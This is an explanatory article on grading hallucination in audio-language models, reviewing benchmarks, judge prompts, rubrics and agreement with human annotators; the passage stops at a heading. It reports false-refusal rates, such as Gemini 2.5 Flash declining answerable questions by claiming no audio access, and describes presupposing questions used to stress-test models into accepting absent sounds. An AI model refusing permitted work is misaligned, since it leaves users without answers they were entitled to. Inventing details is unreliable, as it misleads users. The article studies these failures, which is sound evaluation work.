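# Grading hallucination in audio-language models: reference rubrics, judge prompts and agreement with human annotators

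## What does it mean for an audio-language model to hallucinate, and why is it hard to grade?

A large audio-language model (LALM) takes a recording and a written question and answers in text. A user can give it a voicemail and ask who is calling, or a street recording and ask whether the siren comes before the crash. The answers are usually fluent, but some contain made-up details, such as words nobody spoke, instruments nobody played or prizes a song never won. Researchers call this hallucination, a term borrowed from work on text-only language models. They measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of clips and questions used to compare models. To calculate a hallucination rate from free-text answers, a person or a program must decide whether the model made anything up in each one.

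### What the model has to go on

*Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of an audio-language model, which has three parts. An audio encoder converts the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of sound. An adapter maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model, usually already trained on text, takes the converted sound and the typed question and writes the answer. In *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), for example, the encoder is derived from the speech recogniser Whisper and takes audio in 30-second chunks, the adapter is a small two-layer network, and the language model is Qwen-2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

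The last part, the language model, has the largest role. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls its own version of the design "intentionally asymmetric", with the encoder supplying a stable summary of the sound and the language model handling meaning, context and wording. This matters for hallucination because a model trained on large amounts of human text can write a plausible sentence about almost any scene with very little information from the recording. In *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "modality neglect" for cases where the model relies on the wording of the question, or on what it learned from text, and underuses the audio.

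Earlier systems had a cruder version of the problem because they ran a speech recogniser first and gave the language model only the transcript. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes that recognition errors carried through to the answer and non-verbal cues were lost. The language model in such a system would have received no text from a recording of a doorbell. An LALM receives the sound itself, so it can make mistakes about non-verbal sounds as well as speech.

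What counts as evidence depends on the kind of sound. Speech carries words, emotion, accent, intonation and the speaker's identity. Environmental recordings carry events and their order in time, and music carries instruments, rhythm, genre and mood. Some of these are easier to check than others. A grader can use a good transcript to check whether a speaker mentioned William, but has nothing comparable for deciding whether a piano piece is wistful.

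### One doorbell, four answers

Suppose a model is given a clip that contains only a doorbell and is asked how many times the cat meows. The question's false premise is that the recording contains a cat. This example comes from *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12,000 open-ended questions about music, environmental sound and speech, all written to lead a model to make something up.

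Here are four answers a model might give. The middle column shows correctness scoring, which counts an answer as an error if it doesn't match the one stored right answer (here, that there are no meows).

| Answer | Correctness scoring | Did the model make something up? |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat meows twice." | Wrong | Yes |
| "There is no cat in this recording." | Right | No |
| "I cannot tell from this clip." | Wrong | No |
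| "There is no cat, only a doorbell, and a courier is ringing it." | Right | Yes |

Both columns give a rate of 50% on these four answers, but they disagree on two of them. The "cannot tell" answer counts as an error even though it makes no claim about the sound. The answer that mentions a courier passes because the scorer checks only whether the stored answer is present.

When a clip plainly has no cat in it, "I cannot tell" is a poor answer because it is not useful, but that does not make it a hallucination. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of some 5,700 questions, counts a model's refusal to answer a valid question as a type of hallucination. This is hard to reconcile with its definition of audio hallucination as a claim that the acoustic evidence does not support, because a refusal makes no claim about the sound.

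Researchers disagree more seriously about whether a hallucination has to be false. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats incorrectness as the most basic condition, whether against a source, the facts or an instruction. But if a courier really was at the door, the sentence about the courier is true, even though the model had no way to get it from a chime. Soi and colleagues instead call an answer hallucinated if it presents as fact something the relevant evidence does not support, and grounded otherwise. For a claim about what is in the clip, the evidence is the recording, and an unsupported claim is a context hallucination. For a claim about the world, such as the year a manufacturer first sold this model of doorbell, the evidence is whatever outside sources can confirm, and an unsupported claim is a knowledge hallucination.

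### Mishearing, and leaving things out

A model that calls the doorbell a telephone has misidentified a ringing sound that was in the recording. This is arguably a different mistake from reporting a cat that wasn't there.

In speech, the line between a mishearing and a hallucination is fairly clear. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of speech recognition for older adults, gives "this guy" for "the sky" as an example of a mishearing, and reserves "hallucination" for output unrelated in sound or meaning to what the person said. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule in *HALAS*, paying ten annotators to listen to clips from company earnings calls and mark any stretch of machine transcript that had "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio. Two annotators worked independently on each file and agreed closely. "Thank you" and "okay" were among the most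 common hallucinations, and on average ten stock phrases made up 55% of a system's hallucinations. Some occurred in transcripts that were otherwise nearly perfect, with a word error rate (roughly, wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) of only 6.25%. A count of errors is therefore a bad guide to hallucinations, even where the difference between the two is easy to state.

For sounds other than speech, people disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (Huang, Zaman and Unoki, 2026) sorts the hallucinations in models' descriptions of everyday sounds into four types, one of which is naming the wrong source or material for a sound that is really there. By this definition, the telephone is a hallucination. Counting such errors could more than double the hallucination rate reported for the same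 model on the same clips. The paper reports that 26.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's descriptions contain some hallucination and 18.2% contain a wrong source. One description can contain several types, so the second figure can't simply be subtracted from the first, but the figures for the other three types imply that the rate without source errors would be between about 10% and 25%.

No rule about wording lets a grader tell from an answer why the model gave it. A model might say "The cat meows twice" because it mistook a squeaky two-tone chime for meowing, or because the question asked for a number and it made one up. The practical solution is to grade the claim regardless of its cause, and to specify which claims count. Soi and colleagues do this for their knowledge questions, which test claims about the world, by telling the grader to treat mishearing the clip as "a perception error, not invention".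 The same exception can't apply to context questions, because they test claims about the clip itself.

Omissions are easier to deal with. If the doorbell rings twice and a dog barks faintly behind it, "a doorbell rings" leaves a lot out but makes nothing up. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each description separate marks out of ten for accuracy, completeness and freedom from hallucination. Of the 13 models tested, gpt-4o-mini-audio-preview scored highest on freedom from hallucination, with 7.90, and lowest on completeness, with 1.41. It wrote short, generic descriptions, so it had few chances to make mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on completeness, with 6.39, and got 5.42 for freedom from hallucination. Because a model can achieve a low hallucination rate by saying very little, the rate doesn't measure how much of a recording it has understood. As Huang and colleagues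 point out, tests built from yes-or-no questions tend to mix up failing to report a real sound with reporting an unreal one.

### Why people cannot check everything

Catching a hallucination means reading the whole answer and checking each claim in it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this for text answers to factual questions in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Their 170 answers averaged 11.3 claims each. Three professional annotators checked every claim against web pages the team had already collected, and each spent about three minutes per claim. The work took 294 person-hours and cost about $14,600, or $86 per answer.

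Ten models answering the 12,000 questions of MISHAP-Bench produce 120,000 answers. At the same rate, checking them would cost some ten million dollars and take a hundred people a year. This estimate is rough, because answers about a doorbell may well contain fewer than eleven claims, though the checker also has to listen to the clip. People can also work faster. The annotators in *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of factual claims, labelled roughly 350 claims an hour as simply correct or incorrect. Even at that speed, checking 120,000 answers of the same length would take one person about two working years, and a team would have to start again whenever a new model came out.

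So benchmark builders hand the job to another language model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the general practice, which goes by the name LLM-as-a-judge: one model evaluates the output of another, usually against written criteria, and human ratings remain an important reference for checking the evaluator. The price difference is enormous. For *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled 300,000 short text responses in about an hour for 176 dollars. (It gave one label per response, and from a prompt that held only the question and the response, so this is the cheap end of judging.)

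In audio, the judge usually cannot hear the recording as a human checker can, often because it is a text model. It instead gets an audio description, which is the caption, transcript or metadata that came with the clip. For the doorbell this might be "a doorbell rings twice", which is enough for the judge to mark the cat as a hallucination. In MISHAP-Bench the descriptions range from human-written captions for everyday sounds to bare stroke and pitch labels for recordings of the mridangam, a South Indian drum.

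Reference descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Barański and colleagues found that their annotators frequently flagged errors in the transcripts supplied with the earnings calls, and an arbitrator had to recheck them all. Huang and colleagues started with a public collection of about 5,000 sound clips, each with five human captions, and discarded over a third of the clips because their captions differed too much. They revised the reference captions by hand for the 1,000 clips they used, removing details the original writers had only inferred and adding quiet sounds those writers had left out. A judge working from a caption that omits the faint dog behind the doorbell could mark a model down for mentioning it.

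### How to tell whether a judge agrees with people

The standard check is to have people label a sample of the same answers and compare. The simplest comparison is the agreement rate, the percentage of answers to which two raters give the same label:

agreement rate = (answers with the same label ÷ all answers) × 100%

Take 100 answers. A human labels 40 of them hallucinated, a judge labels 42 hallucinated, and the two give the same label to 90.

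| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Human: grounded | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The agreement rate is 90%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the judge assigned its 42 "hallucinated" labels at random. Both raters would then label 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 of the answers "hallucinated" and 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348 "grounded", so chance agreement is 0.168 + 0.348 = 0.516.

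Cohen's kappa subtracts this share:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.516) ÷ (1 − 0.516) = 0.384 ÷ 0.484, or about 0.79. The judge has covered 79% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means that the raters never differ, and 0 means that they agree no more often than their label proportions alone would produce. A lazy judge shows why the correction is worth making. If it called every answer grounded, it would match the human on 60 answers out of 100, which sounds passable, and its kappa would be exactly 0. (Kappa has a weakness of its own when one label is much rarer than the other.)

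Each number measures agreement on a specific task and does not carry over to others. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91, but their annotators were checking whether questions and stored answers fitted the clips, before any model had replied. The 0.87 from Barański and colleagues is for marking invented words in transcripts. Deciding whether a free-text answer about a doorbell has added an unsupported detail, such as a courier, is a different task, and people's consistency at it has to be measured separately.

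## Does marking answers right or wrong measure hallucination?

Most audio hallucination benchmarks mark answers right or wrong, usually on yes-or-no questions. This would measure hallucination well if every wrong reply contained something made up and no right reply did. The doorbell answers break both conditions. How much this matters depends on what the questions ask and how much the models write in reply.

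### Asking whether a sound is there

In *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024) ran what they describe as the first study of hallucinated sounds in LALMs. They took clips from AudioCaps, a collection of everyday recordings with human captions and sound labels, and asked questions such as "Is there a sound of a dog?" Half the questions named a sound from the clip's labels, and the rest named an absent sound. Answering "yes" to one of the latter counted as a hallucination.

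A model that says yes to nearly every question will score badly on this measure whether or not it perceives sounds that aren't there. The results for SALMONN-7B, an early open model, show this difficulty. It correctly said no to only 14.1% of randomly chosen absent sounds, which suggests a hallucination rate of 86%. But it answered yes to 92.2% of all the questions, so it must have said yes to about 98% of the sounds that were present.

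The choice of absent sound also changes the score. Qwen-Audio-Chat correctly rejected 32.8% of the randomly chosen sounds, but only 16.6% of those that often occur alongside the sounds in the clip. So does the wording. Adding a sentence that told the model to focus on the audio and the question raised SALMONN-7B's F1 score by 32 points on the same clips. (F1 combines the share of absent sounds that the model rejects with the share of its rejections that are right.)

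Kuan and colleagues also asked the models to describe each clip. They extracted the nouns from each description with a text-processing tool and counted any noun missing from the clip's captions and labels as a hallucinated object. By this method, 57.1% of SALMONN-7B's descriptions contained at least one hallucinated object, about the same as the 56.5% for a dedicated captioning system. Because matching nouns can produce errors, they also gave the descriptions and reference captions to GPT-4 and asked it which objects were hallucinated. GPT-4 found at least one in only 36.7% of SALMONN-7B's descriptions.

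So the same model hallucinates 86%, 57% or 37% of the time, depending on the question and the scorer. The drop from 86% to 57% comes with a change of task, so those two figures arguably measure different things. The drop from 57% to 37% is harder to justify, because the scorers graded the same descriptions. Nobody labelled the descriptions by hand, so the study doesn't show which scorer was more accurate.

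*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) extended the yes-or-no format to models that take video with sound. It defines hallucination more narrowly, as reporting a sound because of something in the picture, or an object in the picture because of something in the soundtrack. A typical question is whether a visible but silent car is making a sound. To get more of these mismatches, the researchers made nearly half of their videos by swapping in the soundtrack of another video.

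About 35% of the AVHBench questions ask only whether the sound and the picture match. Kim and colleagues treat these questions as a test of matching ability, separate from their two hallucination tests. That seems right, since a model that wrongly answers "yes" hasn't invented any particular sound or object.

### Turning a reply into a label

Models often answer a yes-or-no question with a sentence or two, which a scorer that compares labels must first reduce to a label. *AHa-Bench* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts audio hallucinations by their source into errors about meaning, errors about sound, and confusions between the two. According to Soi and colleagues, it uses GPT-4o to map each reply to "yes", "no" or "unknown" before comparing it with the stored answer.

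Some good replies are marked wrong at this step. One AHa-Bench question asks whether a goat barks three times, and the stored answer is yes. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the goat doesn't bark, but bleats three times. This is a better answer than the stored one, but its label is "no", so it is marked wrong. Another question asks whether Earth is a planet according to the recording, and the stored answer is no. Gemini replied that the speaker calls Earth a satellite of the Sun and doesn't say whether it is a planet. The natural label for that reply is "unknown", which doesn't match the stored answer either. If Gemini heard the speaker correctly, neither reply contains anything made up.

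HalluAudio uses a simple program instead of a language model at this step. The program converts the reply to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for keywords. "Yes, it does" becomes "yes", "It appears three times" becomes 3, and "I cannot determine" becomes a refusal. The questions are built for this kind of scoring. They come from templates with slots for the names of sounds or words, and one template, for example, asks whether one sound comes before another. HalluAudio classes about a third of the questions as open-ended, but most of those ask for a number or a choice between two options. Only two of the 24 question types, both about what a speaker says, call for a free answer.

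The errors in the published examples include both replies that invent speech and replies that don't. One question asks what the speaker says in a recording that contains no intelligible speech. Several models invented a sentence, including GPT-4o-Audio, which produced one about rising tuition costs. Step-Audio-2-Mini answered that there was white noise, and the researchers mark this as correct. Pengi, an older model, answered "static", which seems to claim nothing more than "white noise", but they list it as an error, along with Kimi-Audio's "I don't know".

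In another example, Qwen2-Audio was asked whether two voices overlap, which they do. It answered yes and added the times at which both people were speaking, to a hundredth of a second. The researchers mark the reply as correct. Keyword matching checks only for the "yes", so the score would be the same if the model had made up all of those times.

A wrong answer doesn't always point to a hallucination, either. Zhao and colleagues say that their definition excludes general capability errors, such as those caused by hard reasoning or ambiguous recordings. But their main measure is accuracy, which doesn't separate these errors from hallucinations. For example, a model that says the quieter of two sounds is louder has contradicted the recording, which fits the definition, but it may also just be bad at comparing loudness.

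A model's answering habits sometimes determine its score. On questions about the order of two musical sounds, seven of the ten models scored exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. These scores probably come from models giving the same kind of reply to every question, so they reveal little about what the models detected in the audio. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report how often each model answers yes. Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio answered yes too often for both speech and everyday sounds, especially when the question was about order or number.

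They also report a false refusal rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. This turns out to be essential for reading the accuracy figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average accuracy of the 11 models tested on speech, at 16.6%, and it also refused often on most of the speech tasks. Asked about the overlapping voices, it replied that it had no access to audio files. Anyone who took accuracy as the opposite of hallucination would call Gemini the worst hallucinator of the 11, when much of its low score came from declining to answer. (Whether a refusal should itself count as a hallucination is a separate argument.)

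### Scoring with a language model

A description has no stored yes-or-no answer to check against, so keyword matching is of little use. Older automatic measures count the words that a description shares with a reference caption, so they would penalise "fireworks exploding" when the caption has "multiple explosions going off". For AudioCapBench, Qiu and colleagues instead used GPT-4.1 as a judge. It receives the reference captions and the model's description, and scores hallucination from 0 (heavy invention) to 10 (the captions support everything in the description).

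Marking hallucination separately from accuracy solves the courier problem in principle, because a description can get credit for the doorbell and still lose marks for the courier. But the average mark isn't a hallucination rate. An average of 5 could mean that half the descriptions are clean and half are entirely invented, or that nearly all of them contain a few invented details. Under the prompt, GPT-4.1 must also give an empty description 0 for everything, so a model that returns nothing gets the same hallucination mark as one that makes everything up. Qiu and colleagues list their reliance on a single judge as a limitation, and they don't compare its marks with human ones.

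Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, used GPT-5.2 as a judge for a much narrower task, deciding whether a reply accepted a sound that wasn't in the clip. To build their test set, AHA-Eval, they started with clips whose captions agreed with one another and had Gemini 3 Pro invent four absent sounds for each clip, two that would suit the scene and two that wouldn't. They then wrote two questions about each sound, a direct one, such as whether seagulls are audible, and one that presupposed the sound, such as how far away the seagulls seem to be.

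The two kinds of question gave very different results. For sounds that didn't suit the scene, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the absent sound in 10.88% of its replies to direct questions and 59.67% of its replies to presupposing ones. For sounds that did suit the scene, the figures were 22.02% and 71.07%. Audio Flamingo 3 had an even larger gap. It accepted only 1.90% of the unsuitable sounds when asked directly, which looks close to perfect, and 87.05% when the question took the sound for granted. (One model, R1-AQA, accepted about 80% of the suitable sounds either way.)

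The same judge scored both kinds of question, so the gap comes from the questions, not the judge. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark made up mostly of direct questions and still describe absent seagulls when a question presupposes them. The choice of question can also reverse the conclusion about whether a remedy works. When Seth and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step, its acceptance of unsuitable sounds fell from 23.58% to 13.56% on direct questions but rose from 68.74% to 82.90% on presupposing ones.

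The AHA-Eval judge agreed with human verdicts on 92.4% of 200 randomly chosen examples. That is encouraging, but hard to interpret without a kappa or the share of each label. Many of the tests in AHA-Eval find hallucination rates of 80% or 90%, and on those a judge that called every reply a hallucination would agree with people nearly as often.

The task is also easier than judging a whole answer. The judge has to decide only about the seagulls, so a reply that rejects them and then adds an imaginary ship's horn passes. The task is harder in the part of AHA-Eval where the researchers add a synthetic voice to the clip, which might mention a dog barking in the distance. "A woman says she heard a dog" is then a correct description, and the judge has to distinguish it from "a dog barks". Seth and colleagues don't say whether the judge did as well on these cases as on the others.

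The table below compares the six benchmarks. The scorers listed for AVHBench and AHa-Bench, and the size listed for AHa-Bench, come from a comparison by Soi and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | Questions | Scorer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuan and colleagues | An object that isn't in the clip | Yes or no; descriptions | Yes/no parsing; noun matching or GPT-4 | 30,220 yes-or-no questions for each way of choosing absent sounds |
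| AVHBench, Kim and colleagues | A sound suggested by the picture, or an object suggested by the sound | Yes or no; descriptions | Label matching; caption measures and GPT-4 | 5,302 questions and 1,106 captions on 2,136 videos |
| AHa-Bench, Cheng and colleagues | An error about meaning or sound, or a confusion of the two | Yes or no; transcription | GPT-4o maps replies to labels; word error rate | 906 questions on 396 clips |
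| HalluAudio, Zhao and colleagues | A claim that the acoustic evidence doesn't support | Mostly yes or no, or a fixed choice | Keywords and rules | 5,720 questions |
| AudioCapBench, Qiu and colleagues | Content that the reference captions don't support | Descriptions | GPT-4.1, marks from 0 to 10 | 1,000 clips |
| AHA-Eval, Seth and colleagues | Acceptance of one named absent sound | Direct and presupposing questions; descriptions | GPT-5.2, accepted or rejected | About 6,500 questions |

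### The case for stored answers

Despite these problems, stored answers have advantages. A keyword search costs almost nothing and gives the same verdict every time, so two laboratories that score the same replies will get the same result. A judge model makes mistakes, which affect every rate it produces. If its provider changes or withdraws it, later scores may no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

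Stored answers also let people check each question and its answer once, before any model has replied, and reuse them for every later model. HalluAudio's checkers rarely disagreed (kappa 0.91), and the team revised or dropped the 4–5% of questions that caused disagreement. Kim and colleagues likewise had people correct wrong answers and discard ambiguous questions.

The scores can be fairly stable too. Zhao and colleagues reworded 1,000 of their questions by hand and tested five models on both versions. Average accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.2%, and no model's score changed by more than 1.8 points. This is reassuring after the 32-point jump that Kuan and colleagues got by adding one sentence, although that sentence directed the model's attention, which a paraphrase doesn't do.

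A simple scorer also misses little when the reply is only yes or no. If a model is asked whether a recording contains a cat and answers "yes" when it doesn't, the answer is both wrong and unsupported by the recording, so scoring correctness and judging groundedness give the same result. For a narrow purpose, such as checking whether a new version of a model accepts fewer absent sounds than the old one, comparing replies with a stored answer is probably the better method. The results should then include how often the model says yes to sounds that are present, because otherwise a change in how often it says yes overall will look like a change in hallucination.

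These advantages shrink as replies get longer. The kappa of 0.91 is evidence that the stored answer to the question about overlapping voices is reliable, but not that the times Qwen2-Audio gave along with its "yes" are correct.

### What people found when they graded the replies

Soi and colleagues tested how far the older scorers differ from human judgement. They collected 1,000 replies to questions from AHa-Bench, 1,000 to questions from HalluAudio and 1,000 to their own questions. Each set came from the same eight open-weight models, in roughly equal shares. People and the team's own judge labelled the replies as grounded or hallucinated. The team also ran the AHa-Bench and HalluAudio replies through those benchmarks' original scorers and expressed the scores as hallucination rates.

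On both older benchmarks, the original scorers gave far higher hallucination rates than human annotators did, while the judge's rates were close to the human ones. Soi and colleagues attribute the difference to replies that admit uncertainty, correct a misleading premise, or give an incomplete answer that the recording supports. On MISHAP-Bench, the judge's rates were again close to the human ones, and both were considerably higher than on the older benchmarks, so the judge doesn't simply pass most replies.

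Correctness scoring can wrongly flag a reply as hallucinated or miss an invented detail, and the comparison measures only the net effect of these two mistakes. Here, the wrongly flagged replies clearly outnumbered the missed inventions. This is expected with questions that invite short replies, because a model that answers in a few words has little room to invent details. The balance could well be different for questions that draw out longer answers.

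The comparison is stronger evidence against the old scorers than for the new judge. If a scorer's hallucination rate is 20 points higher than the human annotators' rate, the scorer and the annotators must disagree on at least 20% of the replies. If the rates are similar, they can still disagree on individual replies, as the doorbell table showed.

The team that defined groundedness also recruited the annotators, wrote their instructions and built the judge. The annotators could listen to the clip, but their tool also displayed the team's rubric, which briefly described what would make an answer to that question hallucinated or grounded. The result therefore shows that the older scorers don't measure groundedness as Soi and colleagues define it, but not that this definition is the right one. If the annotators had followed Zhao and colleagues and counted refusing an answerable question as a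 hallucination, they would have flagged more of the replies, and the gap on HalluAudio would have been smaller.

How much smaller depends on how many of the 1,000 replies were refusals, which depends on the models. One of the eight was Qwen2-Audio, which Zhao and colleagues had singled out for extreme refusal rates on questions about counting and speed. They also report refusals separately from accuracy, a distinction that is lost when a benchmark's score is turned into a single hallucination rate. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the comparison used HalluAudio's scorer rather than from the scorer itself.

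The choice of definition matters much less for replies that correct the question. Gemini's answer about the bleating goat is not a hallucination under any definition in the table, so a scorer that counts it as one is wrong even by its own benchmark's standard.

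## What counts as a grounded answer to an open question?

An open question can have several good answers, so a single stored answer can't cover them all. Soi and colleagues therefore grade answers in MISHAP-Bench on groundedness, which they define as presenting as fact only what the relevant evidence supports. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "relevant evidence" and when a model is presenting something "as fact".

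### Two kinds of evidence

Half of the benchmark's questions are context questions, whose answers the judge checks against the clip's audio description. The other half are knowledge questions, whose answers it checks against outside sources. The judge can search the web for these, but it may not treat the clip as an authority, because the audio description "settles nothing about the world". If a speaker in a clip says that Alberta is a US state, for example, a model can report that the speaker said so, but it hallucinates if it states the claim as fact.

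*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the differences between existing definitions to which "world" the grader checks claims against and which source takes priority when two conflict. In these terms, graders check answers to context questions and knowledge questions against different worlds.

The two definitions differ on claims that nobody can check. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and their formal definition counts an answer as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. "A film student recorded this clip" would therefore pass if no record of the clip's origin existed, but it fails under the rule in MISHAP-Bench because the model has stated as fact something it had no way to establish. Research on summarisation has a similar rule, which counts anything added to a summary as a hallucination if the source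 document doesn't support it, even if it is true. The rule also suits audio, because a recording leaves so much unknown about who made it, where and why that a grader who had to prove such claims false would let most of them through.

### Seven ways to invite a made-up answer

Soi and colleagues took 1,000 clips each of music, everyday sound and speech. The music comes from the Song Describer Dataset and Mridangam Stroke 1.5, the everyday sounds from Clotho and FSD50K, and the speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and Common Voice. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, screened the descriptions that came with the clips, and the team discarded any clip whose description was too vague to check an answer against, such as "Some sounds can be heard." A description like "A wooden door creaks slowly as it opens" is specific enough.

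Another model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, received each clip with its description and wrote two context questions and two knowledge questions, for 12,000 questions in total. Each question uses one of seven strategies meant to prompt a model to hallucinate. Qwen3.6-27B checked that each question applied its strategy correctly, and the team regenerated those that failed.

| Category | Strategy | What the question does | Example |
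|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Contradicted premise | Changes something that is in the clip | How many drum-kit hits can you hear? (The percussive sounds come from a fingerstyle guitar.) |
| Context | Absent premise | Adds something that isn't in the clip | How many times does the cat meow? (There is only a doorbell.) |
| Context | False negation | Denies something that is in the clip | A question that claims the speaker never names William (The transcript contains the name.) |
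| Knowledge | Niche specifics | Asks for an obscure fact | What was the exact date of the atomic strike that followed Hiroshima? |
| Knowledge | Unknowable provenance | Asks for something that no recording could reveal | Who recorded this breaking glass, and with which microphone? |
| Knowledge | False authority | Cites a source that doesn't exist | A question that cites the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas" |
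| Knowledge | False premise | Treats a false statement about the world as background | A question that describes Alberta as a US state |

A model can give a grounded answer to any of these questions. For example, it can point out that the speaker does name William, or give the date of the Nagasaki bombing, 9 August 1945. For the false-authority questions, the team checked that the invented titles didn't belong to real works.

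False negation is unusual because the hallucination is a claim that something is missing. For example, a model contradicts the recording if it agrees that the speaker never says a name that can be heard in it. Of the three kinds of context question, this was the easiest for nine of the ten models tested. Soi and colleagues suggest that models reject a flat denial of something audible more readily than a plausible false detail.

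Among the knowledge questions, those that ask for something unknowable and those that supply something false seem to test different weaknesses. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a text model is given an arithmetic problem that leaves out the price of some items. When the question adds only that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replies that it can't determine the total. When the question instead adds an invented price of $3, the model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers 42 without comment. Using the price is arguably fair, since the question begins "Given that". But on problems based on a written passage, models sometimes also attributed the invented figure to the passage.

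Eight of the ten audio models also hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on questions about provenance. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-Omni, at 54.6% against 1.4%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, though, because a model can guess at a clip's provenance without penalty if it adds "probably".

### The rules for knowledge questions

That allowance is one of many rules for borderline cases in the judge prompt for knowledge questions. Declining to answer is grounded, and so is saying that the clip doesn't give enough information to answer. A guess about who recorded a clip, or with what, is grounded if the model labels it as a guess. The reasoning is that nobody could do better. General knowledge, such as the typical material for a kind of object, is grounded if the model presents it as general. The judge also excuses the model for mishearing the clip.

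An answer counts as hallucinated if it states a recording's provenance without hedging. A wrong name, figure or date for an obscure fact is also hallucinated, even if the model puts "likely" in front of it. So is any measurement of the particular recording, such as its peak frequency or its level in decibels, even if the model calls it approximate.

The strictest rule, which overrides the others, is that an answer counts as hallucinated if it describes what a nonexistent source contains or leaves out. "I haven't read the *Mridangam Rhythm Atlas*, but it deals mainly with South Indian drumming" fails under this rule, even though the model has declined to answer the question. This seems right, because the answer still implies that the book exists despite the disclaimer, and a user might go looking for it. Hallucination rates varied more on these questions than on any other kind, from 12.5%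 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 95.2% for MiMo-Audio.

To see how the rules combine, suppose that a model hears the breaking glass and has to say who recorded it and with which microphone. It replies:

"I can't tell who recorded this. It was probably a hobbyist with a handheld recorder. A plate hits the floor, and the crash peaks at about 4 kHz. Drinking glasses are typically made of soda-lime glass."

| Part of the reply | Rule | Result |
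|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell who recorded this." | Declining is grounded | Grounded |
| "It was probably a hobbyist with a handheld recorder." | A labelled guess about provenance is grounded | Grounded |
| "A plate hits the floor" | Mishearing the clip isn't invention | Grounded |
| "the crash peaks at about 4 kHz" | A measurement of this recording is invention, even if approximate | Hallucinated |
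| "Drinking glasses are typically made of soda-lime glass." | General knowledge, presented as general, is grounded | Grounded |

One unsupported claim makes the whole reply hallucinated. The reply would be grounded if the model left out the frequency, but hallucinated again if it also dropped the word "probably", because it would then state as fact that a hobbyist made the recording.

### Where the rules conflict with the definition

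Some of these rules are stricter than the definition. A model that says the second atomic bomb fell "probably on 8 August 1945" hasn't presented the date as fact, but its answer is graded as hallucinated. "Probably on 9 August" would be graded as grounded. When a question has a findable answer, then, the verdict on a hedged reply depends on whether the reply is right, which is close to correctness scoring. Provenance arguably deserves different treatment, since the model could have known the date but not the microphone. It is still odd that a hedged answer naming an invented microphone passes, while a hedged date that is off by one day fails.

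Elsewhere, the rules are more lenient than the definition. Suppose a model corrects the question about Alberta by saying that it is a Canadian province whose capital is Calgary. The capital is Edmonton, so the model has stated a falsehood as fact. The answer still counts as grounded, because the rules allow a wrong fact in an answer that rejects the question's false claim.

Since the judge excuses mishearing, it can also pass invented sounds. A model could answer the question about the microphone by describing a barking dog that isn't in the clip and still get a grounded verdict. The exception is measurements, which the judge fails even when they are correct. The stated reason is that nobody can read them off a clip, which isn't quite true. Ordinary audio software displays a recording's peak frequency, and anyone with a stopwatch can time a crash.

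Most of these rules make sense if the judge's real task is only to decide whether the model made the error the question was designed to elicit, which is narrower than the definition. Neither the wrong capital in the Alberta example nor the dog was such an error. But Soi and colleagues also want every claim in a reply checked, and they told their human annotators to look for unsupported details even when the main answer was correct. The hallucination rates for knowledge questions are therefore probably best read as the share of replies in which a model accepted a false premise or gave an unsupported specific detail. They likely miss some other falsehoods.

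It can be hard to tell whether a model has accepted a false claim in a question. The MISHAP-Bench rules let a model answer the rest of the question without correcting the claim, provided that the answer makes sense without it. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations in Arabic text answers, includes a question that asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945, and the model replied "In 1945". Under the MISHAP-Bench rules this answer is probably grounded, because the year is right for the graduation that took place. The competition's annotators labelled it hallucinated, which fits its effect on the user, who will now believe that Qabbani graduated from Cairo University.

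Two of the rules about sources are also very hard to tell apart. Saying that "the source cannot settle it" counts as grounded, but saying that a non-existent source doesn't cover the point counts as hallucinated. A careful person could give either label to "The *Atlas* doesn't tell us that."

### Refusals and hedges

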